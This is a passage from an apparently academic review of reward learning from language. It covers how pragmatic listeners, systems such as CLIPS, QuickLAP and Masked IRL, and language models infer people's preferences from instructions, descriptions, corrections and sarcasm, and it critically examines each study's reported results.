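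Giving the robot the better-fitting mixture model didn't help. Milli and Dragan argue that a model can predict behaviour better and yet be worse for inferring preferences. In their example, people have preference A or B and can show three behaviours. In nine observations, people with A show the first behaviour twice and the second once, and people with B show the second twice and the third four times. Only the second behaviour is ambiguous. A model that matches these frequencies exactly makes it equally likely under both preferences, so the robot stays at 50%. A less accurate model that makes it twice as likely under B leads the robot to favour B, which is correct in two of the three ambiguous cases. The accurate model gives the full set of correct preferences a probability of 0.125, and the inaccurate one gives it 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, which would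 reverse the comparison.)

This example works only because the robot starts with even odds, although six of the nine observations come from people with B. If its prior matched the data, the accurate model would do better. But the general point still holds when every available model is partly wrong, because a model can predict better by capturing habits unrelated to what people want.

The objection applies differently to speech, because someone who tells a robot what to do has chosen the words for the robot, while someone walking past a lawn may not be thinking of it. The doubtful assumption is instead how broadly the speaker meant the advice to apply. In the mushroom task, the closest equivalent to Milli and Dragan's literal robot is a listener that assumes H = 1.

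### Inferring the horizon as well

Sumers and colleagues propose that the listener treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the reward:

L₁(w | u, s) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over the possible horizons H

The listener works out how likely a guide with each combination of weights and horizon would be to say u, then adds up the results across horizons for each set of weights.

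In the solid green example, suppose the listener considers H = 1 and H = 4 equally likely. A guide thinking only about this patch is more likely to recommend the best mushroom in it, so the instruction raises the probability that H = 1 to 0.64. The listener still mistakenly raises the probability that spots are worthless, but only to 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the listener that assumed H = 4.

In the full model, the choice between instructing and describing is another clue, because guides with short horizons tend to instruct and guides with long ones tend to describe. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a patch where the spotted red mushroom is best. Both "Take the spotted red mushroom" and "Spotted is worth +1" lead the listener to take it. But the instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener draws cautious conclusions about other patches. The description suggests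 a horizon H greater than 1 and that spots are valuable everywhere.

This approach requires a listener that revises its view of the speaker, and a language model may not do this. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), language models were given a speaker who meant her instructions literally. Even when feedback suggested that reading more into her words was probably a mistake, Claude kept to the contextual interpretation in 92.4% of cases.

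### Results with people's advice

Sumers and colleagues tested these listeners on the 2,772 utterances from their tourist experiment. They measured the reward each listener would earn per mushroom, averaged over all 84 possible patches. Picking at random earns 0, and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. They also measured regret, the total reward a learner loses over 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom.

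| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No utterance | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All four pragmatic listeners beat the literal one. The cautious listener that assumed H = 1 gained the least, probably in part because that assumption was wrong for two thirds of the advice. About equal numbers of tourists in the experiment had one, two or four patches to visit.

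The listener that assumed H = 4 was also wrong for about two thirds of it, but still did much better than the literal listener. The earlier simulations, which seem to conflict with this result, tested only speakers with a horizon of 1. They also used a much more reliable speaker (β = 10 instead of 3) and added up rewards over the horizon without dividing by H. Both choices make the listener draw stronger conclusions from each utterance, so a wrong assumption does more damage.

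Surprisingly, the listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the model exactly. For example, a participant might recommend a mushroom in the present patch even though the tourist had three more patches to visit. In that case, the kind of utterance is a better clue to its intended scope than the itinerary is.

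However, this advantage is fragile. It averages only 0.011 per mushroom, and the test behind it treats all the utterances as independent, although they came from only 99 people. It also depends on β, which Sumers and colleagues chose by trying values from 1 to 10 on the same data. At β = 1, the listener that knew the horizon earned more than the other pragmatic listener (0.87 against 0.85), and at β = 2 the two earned the same. The pragmatic listeners' advantage over the literal listener is much more secure, since both pragmatic listeners earned at least 0.85 at every value of β.

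To measure regret, Sumers and colleagues let each learner combine the advice with its own experience of picking mushrooms. The learners chose in the same way as those in the object-collecting game, except that they favoured weights that fitted the advice. Taking the advice literally reduced regret by 1.9 points over 25 choices compared with no advice. Inferring the horizon reduced regret by another 0.7, and knowing the horizon reduced it by 0.8. The order of these two reverses here, probably because a listener unsure of the horizon ends up with vaguer beliefs about the weights.

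Part of the literal learner's regret arose because it took the mushroom named in an instruction whenever that mushroom was available, even after its own experience showed that another was better. A literal learner that stopped following instructions in such cases would presumably have closed some of the gap.

### Where the gain comes from

The listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.42 more per mushroom than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. The gain on instructions makes sense because an instruction taken literally helps only in patches that contain the named mushroom. Treating it as evidence about features makes it useful in other patches too.

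The loss on descriptions occurs because the speaker model gives no preference to true claims. Suppose a patch holds one spotted mushroom and two others worth 0, with H = 1 and β = 3. The listener considers the values from −2 to +2 equally likely for spotted, and the guide can claim any of them except 0. A guide for whom spots are worth +2 does almost as well by claiming +1, because the forager will usually take the spotted mushroom either way. A guide for whom spots are worth 0 could make any of the claims. A listener who hears "Spotted is worth +1" therefore assigns a probability of only 39% to +1, with 35% for +2 and 23% for 0.

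The pragmatic listener discounts more extreme statements more heavily. After "Spotted is worth +2", its average estimate is only 1.2. The true descriptions in the experiment included two such statements, that green is worth +2 and blue −2, and these are also the most useful facts about the mushrooms. The listener benefits from inferring that features the guide didn't mention probably matter less, which happens to be true of the patterns in this world. On average, that benefit doesn't make up for doubting what the guide said. A speaker model that also values truth would remove much of this doubt.

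These averages imply that a simpler listener, which inferred weights from instructions but took descriptions literally, would have earned about 0.97, more than any of the five in the table. In this task, then, pragmatic inference was worth using only for utterances whose literal meaning left a lot open. In the object-collecting game, by contrast, the rules inspired by Grice helped most with descriptions. But teachers there often wrote fragments such as "pink circles", which need interpretation, while the mushroom menus produced complete statements of a feature and its value.

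The results are a good argument for inferring the horizon instead of assuming one, but they don't fully answer Milli and Dragan. Joint inference protects a listener only from errors its designers thought of. Sumers and colleagues' listener considered six possible horizons but not that a guide might prefer to tell the truth, so no amount of honest advice could have taught it to believe such a guide. Alice's robot can at least stay uncertain about lava, because lava's value is one of the unknowns in its calculation.

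## Combining what people say with the actions they point to or perform

Suppose a traveller tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight," and that flight is also the most expensive one on the screen. From the choice of flight alone, the assistant could conclude that she likes JetBlue, likes paying more, or both. But she named the airline when she could have said "the expensive flight," so the airline probably matters more to her. She may still prefer a cheaper flight when the airline is the same.

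The guide in the mushroom model either names an action or describes a feature, but this request does some of each. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) builds a listener for such requests that learns from both the flight a person refers to and the words they use for it.

### Choosing a flight and describing a preference

The listener inverts a speaker model with Bayes' rule, and the speaker has two aims:

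S₁(u | w, s) = α · P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

Here u is the utterance, w is the person's weights and s is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability of u from someone who only wants the assistant to book the right flight now. P_reward is the probability of u from someone describing their preferences in general, so it doesn't depend on the flights on offer. The number α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, is similar to the horizon. At α = 1, the speaker thinks only about the present booking.

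The action term has two parts:

P_action(u | w, s) = Σ P_refer(u | a, s) · P_opt(a | w, s), summed over the flights a

P_opt is the probability that someone with weights w wants flight a. It follows the exponential choice rule, but Lin and colleagues treat the speaker as perfectly reliable because people in their data mostly asked for their best option. P_refer is the probability of using the words u for flight a, and it is high when those words would lead an ordinary instruction-following program to pick that flight.

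With α = 1, this becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the words clearly identify one flight, P_refer is the same whatever the person's weights are, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving only P_opt. The listener then infers which weights would make that flight the best choice, and would draw the same conclusion from "the expensive flight" as from "the JetBlue flight". Lin and colleagues point out that earlier systems made this assumption implicitly when they translated instructions into actions and then inferred rewards from the actions.

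Averaging two probabilities amounts to assuming that the traveller tosses a weighted coin to decide whether her words will identify a flight or describe her preferences. The mushroom guide instead adds up the present and future benefits of each utterance, and so favours one that does well on both.

A made-up example shows what each term contributes. The screen shows an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight, and the listener considers four kinds of traveller equally likely. These travellers would mention JetBlue when describing their preferences with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, in the order of the table. Someone who wants the JetBlue flight is equally likely to identify it by airline or by price. The listener hears "I'd like the JetBlue flight."

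| Traveller | Action only | Reward only | Combined (α = 0.5) | Combined, after a click on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves JetBlue, indifferent to price | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Loves expensive flights, indifferent to airline | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Loves JetBlue, slightly prefers cheap flights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Loves cheap flights, slightly prefers JetBlue | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

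The action term rules out the traveller who loves cheap flights, because she would have asked for the Delta flight. The reward term makes the traveller who loves expensive flights unlikely. The combined listener makes each of these inferences only halfway, because its beliefs after a single utterance are always an average of those the two terms give separately. If the traveller also clicks on the flight, the click shows for certain which one she wants, so the listener can rule out the lover of cheap flights. Lin and colleagues suggest adding such clicks but did not test them.

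### Six rounds of booking flights

To collect realistic requests, they paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as customer and assistant. The customer received a random weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of eight flight features, such as carrier, price and stops. In the first round, the customer saw three flights and described the best one. Each of the next five rounds had three new flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to give descriptions that would also help in later rounds.

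The resulting dataset, FLIGHTPREF, contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some customers wrote "jetblue one" or "anything but american", while others tried to list all their preferences. One wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies the flight but reveals little about what to book next time.

For the test, the artificial listeners read the customers' messages from 91 games. After each message, they tried to pick the customer's best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

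| Listener | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Combined (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Oracle that picks the better single source in each round | 62.9% |

For comparison, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%, so the combined listener had learned slightly less than the equivalent of three weights.

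Lin and colleagues emphasize that the combined listener is 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than the action-only one, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. Five of those points come from treating the words as a description of preferences. Using the flight as well adds only 1.3 points, a small though statistically significant gain.

The words were more useful early in a game, because customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. Later messages often repeated those features, whereas each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features. The combined listener's advantage over the reward-only one was significant only after five or more utterances.

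The oracle's 62.9% shows how much accuracy is lost by fixing α. The reward-only listener did much better on a long message about avoiding Delta and American, while the action-only one did much better on "the cheaper the better", even though that phrase plainly describes a preference. The chosen flight gives information about the other features, which the phrase leaves out. A listener could try to infer α from each utterance, as Sumers and colleagues' listener inferred the horizon. Lin and colleagues leave this for future work.

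The test probably overstates how well the method would work for ordinary customers, because it used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two players had communicated best. The preferences were artificial, so some customers had to want as many stops as possible. A real assistant could start by assuming that most people like cheap, direct flights, so it would have less to learn from what they say.

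### What the alternative messages added

An appendix tests whether the listener gains anything from considering what else a customer could have said. Suppose a program scores how well each phrase suits each customer. For a customer who loves both JetBlue and low prices, "jetblue" and "cheap" each score 4. For one who loves only JetBlue, "jetblue" scores 3 and "cheap" scores 1. When a listener without a speaker model hears "jetblue", it gives the customer who loves both a probability of 4/(4 + 3), or about 0.57.

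The pragmatic listener first calculates how often each customer would say "jetblue". The customer who loves both would say it half the time, and the other customer would say it three quarters of the time. The probability that the speaker is the customer who loves both is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 0.40. Because the speaker didn't mention price, the listener infers that price probably matters less.

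Lin and colleagues tried two listeners without pragmatic modelling. One reused the trained scores and reached 53.6%, and the other learned to predict weights directly from words and reached 52.7%. Neither used the flights as evidence, so the fair comparison is with the reward-only listener, which reached 57.8%. On that comparison, pragmatic modelling added 4.2 and 5.1 points. Adding the flights raised the score by only another 1.3 points, to the combined listener's 59.1%. Their table compares the two listeners with that higher score, which makes the gain from pragmatic modelling look like five or six points.

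The program took its list of alternatives from short messages that other customers had written, a sensible way to avoid guessing what people might say. The pragmatics is fairly shallow, though, because the speaker in the reward term describes preferences without planning for what the listener will conclude. Lin and colleagues found no improvement when they added such planning.

The exact scores are now mainly of historical interest because the programs read messages with BERT-base, a text encoder from the 2010s that is far weaker than current language models. The base listener picked the right flight only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues excluded the rounds the base listener got wrong, the combined listener's lead over the reward-only one after six observations grew from two points to six. A modern language model would presumably misread fewer requests, so actions might contribute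 more today.

### Inferring a shared goal from words and steps

In FLIGHTPREF, the listener has to work out from the words which flight the customer means, so the flight isn't really separate evidence. A robot working beside somebody can also see what that person does. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that uses this additional evidence. In the main example, a person asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys, and the robot uses the person's movements to work out which one they need.

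CLIPS assumes that a person with a goal makes a joint plan for reaching it, in which the robot does part of the work. The person then carries out their own part and may describe some of the plan in words. To model what the person says, CLIPS runs the plan forward to list upcoming actions, keeps the important ones (such as picking up keys or unlocking doors), and selects a few at random. A language model then gives the probability that someone would express those actions in the words the robot heard.

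To infer the goal g and plan π, the robot multiplies the evidence over all the time steps t:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) · Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

The first probability in the product is for what the person said, and the second is for what the person did. The formula leaves out the robot's own actions. Otherwise, a robot that has been standing still would count that as part of the joint plan and infer that the person's goal needs no help.

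A robot can learn much more by multiplying the evidence from a person's words and actions than by using either alone. Suppose there are four gems, and the yellow, red and green ones are behind red doors. The request for a red key rules out the blue gem and leaves the other three with a probability of 0.33 each. The person's steps are three times as likely if the person is heading for the yellow or blue gem as for the red or green one, which by itself gives yellow a probability of 0.38. Multiplying the two sources of evidence raises that to 0.60. Averaging the two beliefs, as Lin and colleagues' model does, would keep it below 0.38.

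The robot uses these probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost to the team, so it can help before it is sure of the goal. In one test problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the robot fetches both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems in a grid with doors, keys and four gems. They also had 100 people judge 15 of the problems each. In the table, precision is the share of chosen keys and doors that were correct, and recall is the share of correct ones that were chosen.

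| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal instruction following | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Inferring the goal from actions alone was little better than guessing among four gems, but using actions and words together was much better than using words alone. The same happened on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the probability of the true goal was 0.37 from words alone, 0.25 from actions alone and 0.63 from both. In a typical problem, somebody puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to infer that it should bring three of each.

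In the grid, the system's judgements also closely matched people's average ratings, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for a typical participant. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, did poorly, but it received only the last frame of each scene and no examples, so its scores don't show how current models would do.

These results are less informative about how people choose their words, because the participants judged what a speaker wanted but did not speak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, drawing on what they had seen people do in exploratory studies, and many of the problems require the robot to combine words with actions. The system also considers every possible goal and plan, which becomes impractical when there are many, and it cannot ask a question when it is unsure.

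### Words that explain a correction

CLIPS infers what a person wants at the moment. QuickLAP, the system from Abi Nader and colleagues that combines remarks with physical corrections, learns lasting preferences. After a driver tugs the steering wheel and says something, the system changes the weight of feature i by

vᵢ / (vᵢ + σᵢ²) · (σᵢ² · Δᵢ + μᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is how much the tug changed the feature, and μᵢ is the change in weight that a language model inferred from the words. The variance σᵢ² of μᵢ shrinks as the model's confidence grows. The prior variance vᵢ is about 1 for features the driver is talking about and one millionth for all others. Abi Nader and colleagues derive this formula by treating μᵢ as a noisy, normally distributed measurement of the change the driver wants, and combining it with a simplified version of the exponential choice rule for the tug.

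Take the earlier example of a swerve away from a cone (Δ = 0.4) and towards a puddle (Δ = −0.3). Without words, the system would raise the weight on keeping away from cones by 0.4 and lower the one for puddles by 0.3, although the driver may not like puddles at all. If she says "Stay away from cones" and the language model suggests a change of 2 with confidence 0.9, the weight for cones rises by 1.98 and the one for puddles hardly moves. If she only says "Stay away!" and the suggestion for cones is 1 with confidence 0.3, that weight rises by 0.49, close to what the tug alone would have done. (These figures use the paper's formula for turning confidence into variance, with its scale set to 1.)

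To keep the system stable, Abi Nader and colleagues limit the language model's suggestion to five times the change that the tug caused. If the tug didn't affect a feature, the limit is zero and words about that feature change nothing, a drawback they don't discuss. For example, a driver on an empty road could not warn the car about cyclists.

In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones, using a measure of squared error:

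| Simulation | Physical corrections only | With words (QuickLAP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes with several of each | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

The reported reduction of over 70% therefore holds only for the two simplest roads. Even the 87% is uncertain, because the 0.076 has a standard error of 0.109. More specific remarks worked better. Averaged over the roads, the error was 0.28 after "Be careful" and 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone."

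A version that used only the language model's estimates did about as well as the full system in these simulations and in a pilot study with 12 expert users. However, this version still gave the language model information about how the correction had changed each feature, so it wasn't learning from words alone. Without that information, the error was much higher.

When 15 non-experts used a real steering wheel, the full system had significantly lower error than the language model's estimates alone (p = 0.015) or physical corrections alone (p = 0.040), and participants preferred it to both. They often said things such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the system's features, so the physical correction had to supply the missing information. The system still worked when one person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and when another said "coin"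 instead of "cone". Participants found the full system easier to understand than one that learned only from corrections, but not significantly easier to use.

### Words that explain a demonstration

A full demonstration leaves the same ambiguity as a short correction. If somebody guides a robot arm holding a mug of coffee along a curved path, they may be avoiding a laptop, staying near a person, or just moving in a curve. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use an accompanying instruction to identify which parts of the scene matter.

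Hwang and colleagues represent each moment of the robot's task with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. Given "Stay away from the laptop", a language model labels each number relevant or irrelevant. During training, they randomly alter the numbers labeled irrelevant and penalize the reward model if its output changes. This encourages the reward model to ignore those numbers but lets the demonstrations override a labeling mistake. Setting the numbers to zero would permanently hide any important ones that were mislabeled.

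If the instruction is only "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between its start and end. A detour around the table suggests the person meant "Stay away from the table". The interpretation depends on the path the person could have taken but didn't, much as an implicature depends on the words a speaker could have used.

In simulation, a method that only fed the instruction into the reward model needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the new method to reach similar accuracy. A method that set the supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to a third more. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the paths the new method chose lost 45% less reward than those the simpler method chose. They lost 59% less when the researchers supplied perfect marks, so the language model's mistakes still reduced performance.

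Clarifying vague instructions helped too, but less reliably. The language model's suggestions included the intended meaning 76% of the time. The F1 score for marking the relevant numbers was 0.67 with vague instructions, 0.78 with clarified ones, and 0.88 with instructions that were clear from the start. The test results for the final reward models are somewhat inflated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run. The test also covered only preferences about a single object.

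### Correcting the list of features

All these systems start with a fixed description of the world, so they can't easily use an instruction about anything outside it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people change that description. Suppose a robot carrying coffee is tracking its distance from a bowl, and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the distance to the laptop as a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It then broadens the feature to cover all electronic devices and removes the distance to the bowl as irrelevant. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature in the new description.

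The researchers compared this system with three alternatives on seven navigation problems, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). It scored at least 0.91 on every problem, and 0.99 on the one that required adding, broadening and removing features. On that problem, a system that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the list in one step scored 0.78. The language model's scores varied from 0.64 to 0.99 across the problems, so dividing the task into separate edits seems to have made the results more consistent.

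The difference grew over sequences of five corrections, because the other systems accumulated irrelevant features. In a user study, 12 people watched a simulated robot and typed their own corrections to teach it preferences the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They rated the full system significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only and remove-only systems.

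The strict division between words and demonstrations discards some information. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", she is asking for a larger weight on a feature the robot already has, but the system ignores that part of her request. By contrast, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that moving a robot cannot express a preference about how two objects should be positioned relative to each other. People have to state the preference or rearrange the objects.

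### Which systems model the speaker's choice

A system that models word choice should be able to draw different conclusions when two people refer to the same thing in different words, because it compares what each person said with what they could have said instead. Lin and colleagues' listener does this by assigning a probability to each message on its list, so it can infer different preferences from "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" even when both refer to the same flight.

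CLIPS has a partial speaker model. It assigns probabilities to utterances, but its speaker chooses at random which parts of the plan to mention, rather than choosing the most helpful ones. This still allows some inference if every selection is equally likely. A request for one key is then stronger evidence for a plan with one important action than for a plan with three, because a speaker with the longer plan could have mentioned other things. But the model cannot represent a person who says "the red key by the door" because "the red key" would confuse the robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover every reason for preferring one utterance to another.

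QuickLAP only extracts the content of what the driver says, although the paper motivates the method by describing a driver who chooses words that would move the car's weights towards hers if the car understood them. The system never calculates the probability of those words. It treats the language model's estimate as a measurement, much as the learner in the object-collecting game treated tone. Similarly, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* writes down Bayes' rule with a probability for the owner's correction, but then asks a language model directly for the best list of features. Masked IRL has no probability for utterances, though it uses the path the person rejected.

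These systems may still pick up implicatures if their language model does so on its own, but they can also lose them. An owner who wanted coffee kept away from all her electronics could have said so. By the maxim of quantity, her mentioning only the laptop is some evidence that she is less worried about the phone beside it. The feature-editing system broadens her request anyway, based on what people usually want. That is often a good guess, but the paper describing the system acknowledges that such common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs to learn from its owner.

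None of the three robot systems has a version with explicit alternative utterances for comparison, so their results don't show whether modelling the speaker's choice would help. CLIPS does much better than literal instruction following, but it also uses the person's actions and goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its speaker model. The clearest measurement of that effect is still the four to five points reported in Lin and colleagues' appendix, which come from a game with eight features and an old text encoder.

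## Whether language models read feedback as people mean it

Lin and colleagues' listener was limited to short messages that other customers had written, and the mushroom listener was limited to 39 utterances, each with a fixed meaning. A language model removes that limit because it can respond to any sentence. Designers can ask it directly what a remark shows about the speaker's preferences, as Abi Nader and colleagues do with a driver's comments. Or they can keep the Bayesian listener and use the language model to supply the literal meaning of each utterance and the list of things the speaker could have said instead, both of which researchers used to write by hand.

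### Asking the model or putting it inside a listener

Asking the model directly is simpler, but without an explicit speaker model, the designer can't control assumptions such as the horizon or adjust for an owner who is always polite. The answer also mixes what the owner said with what the model inferred. If the answer is that she wants the robot in the living room, she may have said so, or she may only have complained about the kitchen.

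An explicit listener keeps these things separate, but it needs a finite list of possible preferences and alternative utterances, and a language model that gives sensible probabilities. It also assumes that the language model can act as the literal listener, which is doubtful because language models learn from text whose writers often meant more than they said. In the cookie example, a literal listener who hears "some" should give a probability of 0.5 to Alice having left a few, but a language model might already give the pragmatic listener's 0.75. The pragmatic calculation would then raise this to 0.83, counting the implicature twice.

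*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches using a party game. The speaker sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites and gives a clue. The listener then guesses the number. On the scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "early winter" for a target of 70, and other people's guesses averaged 76. The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each, and collected 40 human guesses for each clue.

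The larger language models guessed nearly as accurately as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family usually had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. To build the explicit Rational Speech Acts listener, Qiu and colleagues took each model's probabilities for the possible numbers as the literal meaning of a clue and had the model write an alternative clue for each number. Adding this step did not significantly improve accuracy.

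They think the main reason is that the models were too sure of their first guesses. If a model gives one number a probability of 98% and another 2%, the pragmatic step has to favour the second by 49 to 1 to make them equally likely. Giving the models better or worse alternative clues made little difference, which fits this explanation. The models may also have been reasoning pragmatically already, since those that wrote out their reasoning often compared the clue with alternatives.

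Explicit inference did help when the models gave the clues. Qwen3 32B wrote 32 candidate clues and favoured those that would let a simulated listener recover the target. The table shows the average error of the listeners' guesses, in points on the scale.

| Source of the clue | People guessing | Qwen3 32B guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model, direct answer | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Model, direct answer with explicit inference | 11.9 | 7.7 |
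| Model, step-by-step reasoning | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Model, step-by-step reasoning with explicit inference | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Person | 9.0 | 9.9 |

Qwen3 32B's best clues seem better than people's when the model itself is the listener, but they are clearly worse when the listeners are human. A system that uses one language model to simulate both sides of a conversation can therefore overestimate how well people will understand it, and a reward learner that simulates its own teacher could make a similar mistake.

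Explicit inference has also improved comprehension in at least one case. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) studied remarks about prices, which people often exaggerate. A Rational Speech Acts model that used a language model's probability estimates matched people's interpretations better than the language model's direct answers did. A version that took only prior beliefs from the language model matched them better still. This suggests that the language model was worse at estimating what people would say than what is likely to be true, which is a problem for reward learning because a pragmatic listener relies on estimates of what people would say.

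### Judging words and choosing them

A language model's skill as a judge does not guarantee that it can speak well or estimate what a speaker would say, two abilities that are related. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested models as speakers and as judges on the same items in three tasks. The first used questions with a false assumption, such as the age of the current king of France. Models had to reject the assumption in their own answer or judge whether another answer rejected it. In the second, they had to choose between words such as "a" and "the", or judge a sentence that contained one of them. "A sun" is odd, for example, because it suggests there are several. In the third, they had to complete a logical conclusion or judge whether it followed.

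| Task | Model | Accuracy when judging | Accuracy when producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions (political claims) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Word choice | Qwen-3-14B | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Word choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Word choice | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Deduction | GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge better than they produce. This holds for ten of the 14 models on word choice and for five of the six comparisons on false assumptions, which covered only three models on two datasets. On deduction it holds for just six of 14, and the evidence is weak because most models' judgements were about as accurate as guessing between true and false, and several got low production scores partly because the scoring program couldn't parse their answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce better than they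 judge on word choice, so the conclusion may not apply to newer models.

In the judging role, which the study calls "listening", a model only has to recognize appropriate wording, not infer what a speaker wants, so the study is only indirectly relevant to feedback. Whether a model judged an item correctly also often didn't predict whether it produced the right answer for that item. Good judgement about wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can supply the speaker probabilities an explicit listener needs.

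### Sarcasm and indirect complaints

A basic Rational Speech Acts listener cannot recognize a complaint when a robot knocks over a plant and its owner says "Great job." If "Great job" is literally true only when the owner is pleased, the literal listener gives displeasure a probability of zero. The model's speaker, who chooses words for that listener, would then never say "Great job" when displeased, so the pragmatic listener rules out displeasure too. *(RSA)²* (2025) proves that this happens with any reading that conflicts with the literal meaning. To allow such readings, it adds a variable for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as sincerity or irony, which the listener infers along with the meaning.

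Suppose the listener is 90% sure from the broken pot that the owner is displeased. Suppose also that a pleased owner would say "Great job" half the time, and a displeased one would say it ironically 10% of the time. If the owner says "Great job", the probability that she is displeased is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05), or 64%. A sentiment tool that uses only the words would classify the remark as strong praise.

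*Sarc7* (2025), a test covering seven types of sarcasm, reports that language models generally do poorly at classifying and producing it. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) points out that sarcasm tests mostly check whether a text is sarcastic. They therefore measure whether a model would get the sign of the feedback right, but not whether it would identify what the speaker objected to. For example, the plant's owner may care about the plant, the noise or the mess on the carpet.

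Some complaints state the problem without any word of disapproval. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) uses a simulated film recommender whose users write feedback such as "The recommendations are not X". The prompt for the language model that extracts their preferences explains that this means the user wants X, so the system's results can't show whether the model would have inferred the meaning without being told. A person would probably infer it easily, because few people mention that a list contains no comedies unless they wanted one.

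A follow-up message also may not be feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns from what users write after seeing a response and assumes that, on average, feedback asks for something they would like better. It acknowledges that a follow-up may instead move on to the next part of the task. If someone asks for a recipe and then for a shopping list, the second request is little evidence of whether the recipe was good.

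Faint praise such as "it was okay" poses a different problem from sarcasm, because its meaning depends on how kind the speaker is. The party game offers some indirect evidence here, since models can place a phrase on a scale about as well as people can. But the players had no need to spare anyone's feelings, so a model could do well in the game and still take a polite reviewer's "okay" at face value.

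### Withdrawing an inference

An implicature can be false even when the speaker told the truth. "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that the speaker didn't eat them all, but she can add "in fact, all of them" without contradicting herself. Linguists call this cancelability. A listener who hears the addition should drop the inference but keep believing the literal statement, which requires telling the two apart.

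In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues tested whether language models learn when to fill in details that a particular speaker leaves out. The model builds structures from coloured blocks on a grid. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, which suggests that these should be blue too. Each speaker gives 12 incomplete instructions like this and eight complete ones. Inferring the missing details is always right with Pragmatic Pia, but with Literal Lisa it is right for only four of the 12. The model sees the correct structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker's missing details it can reliably infer.

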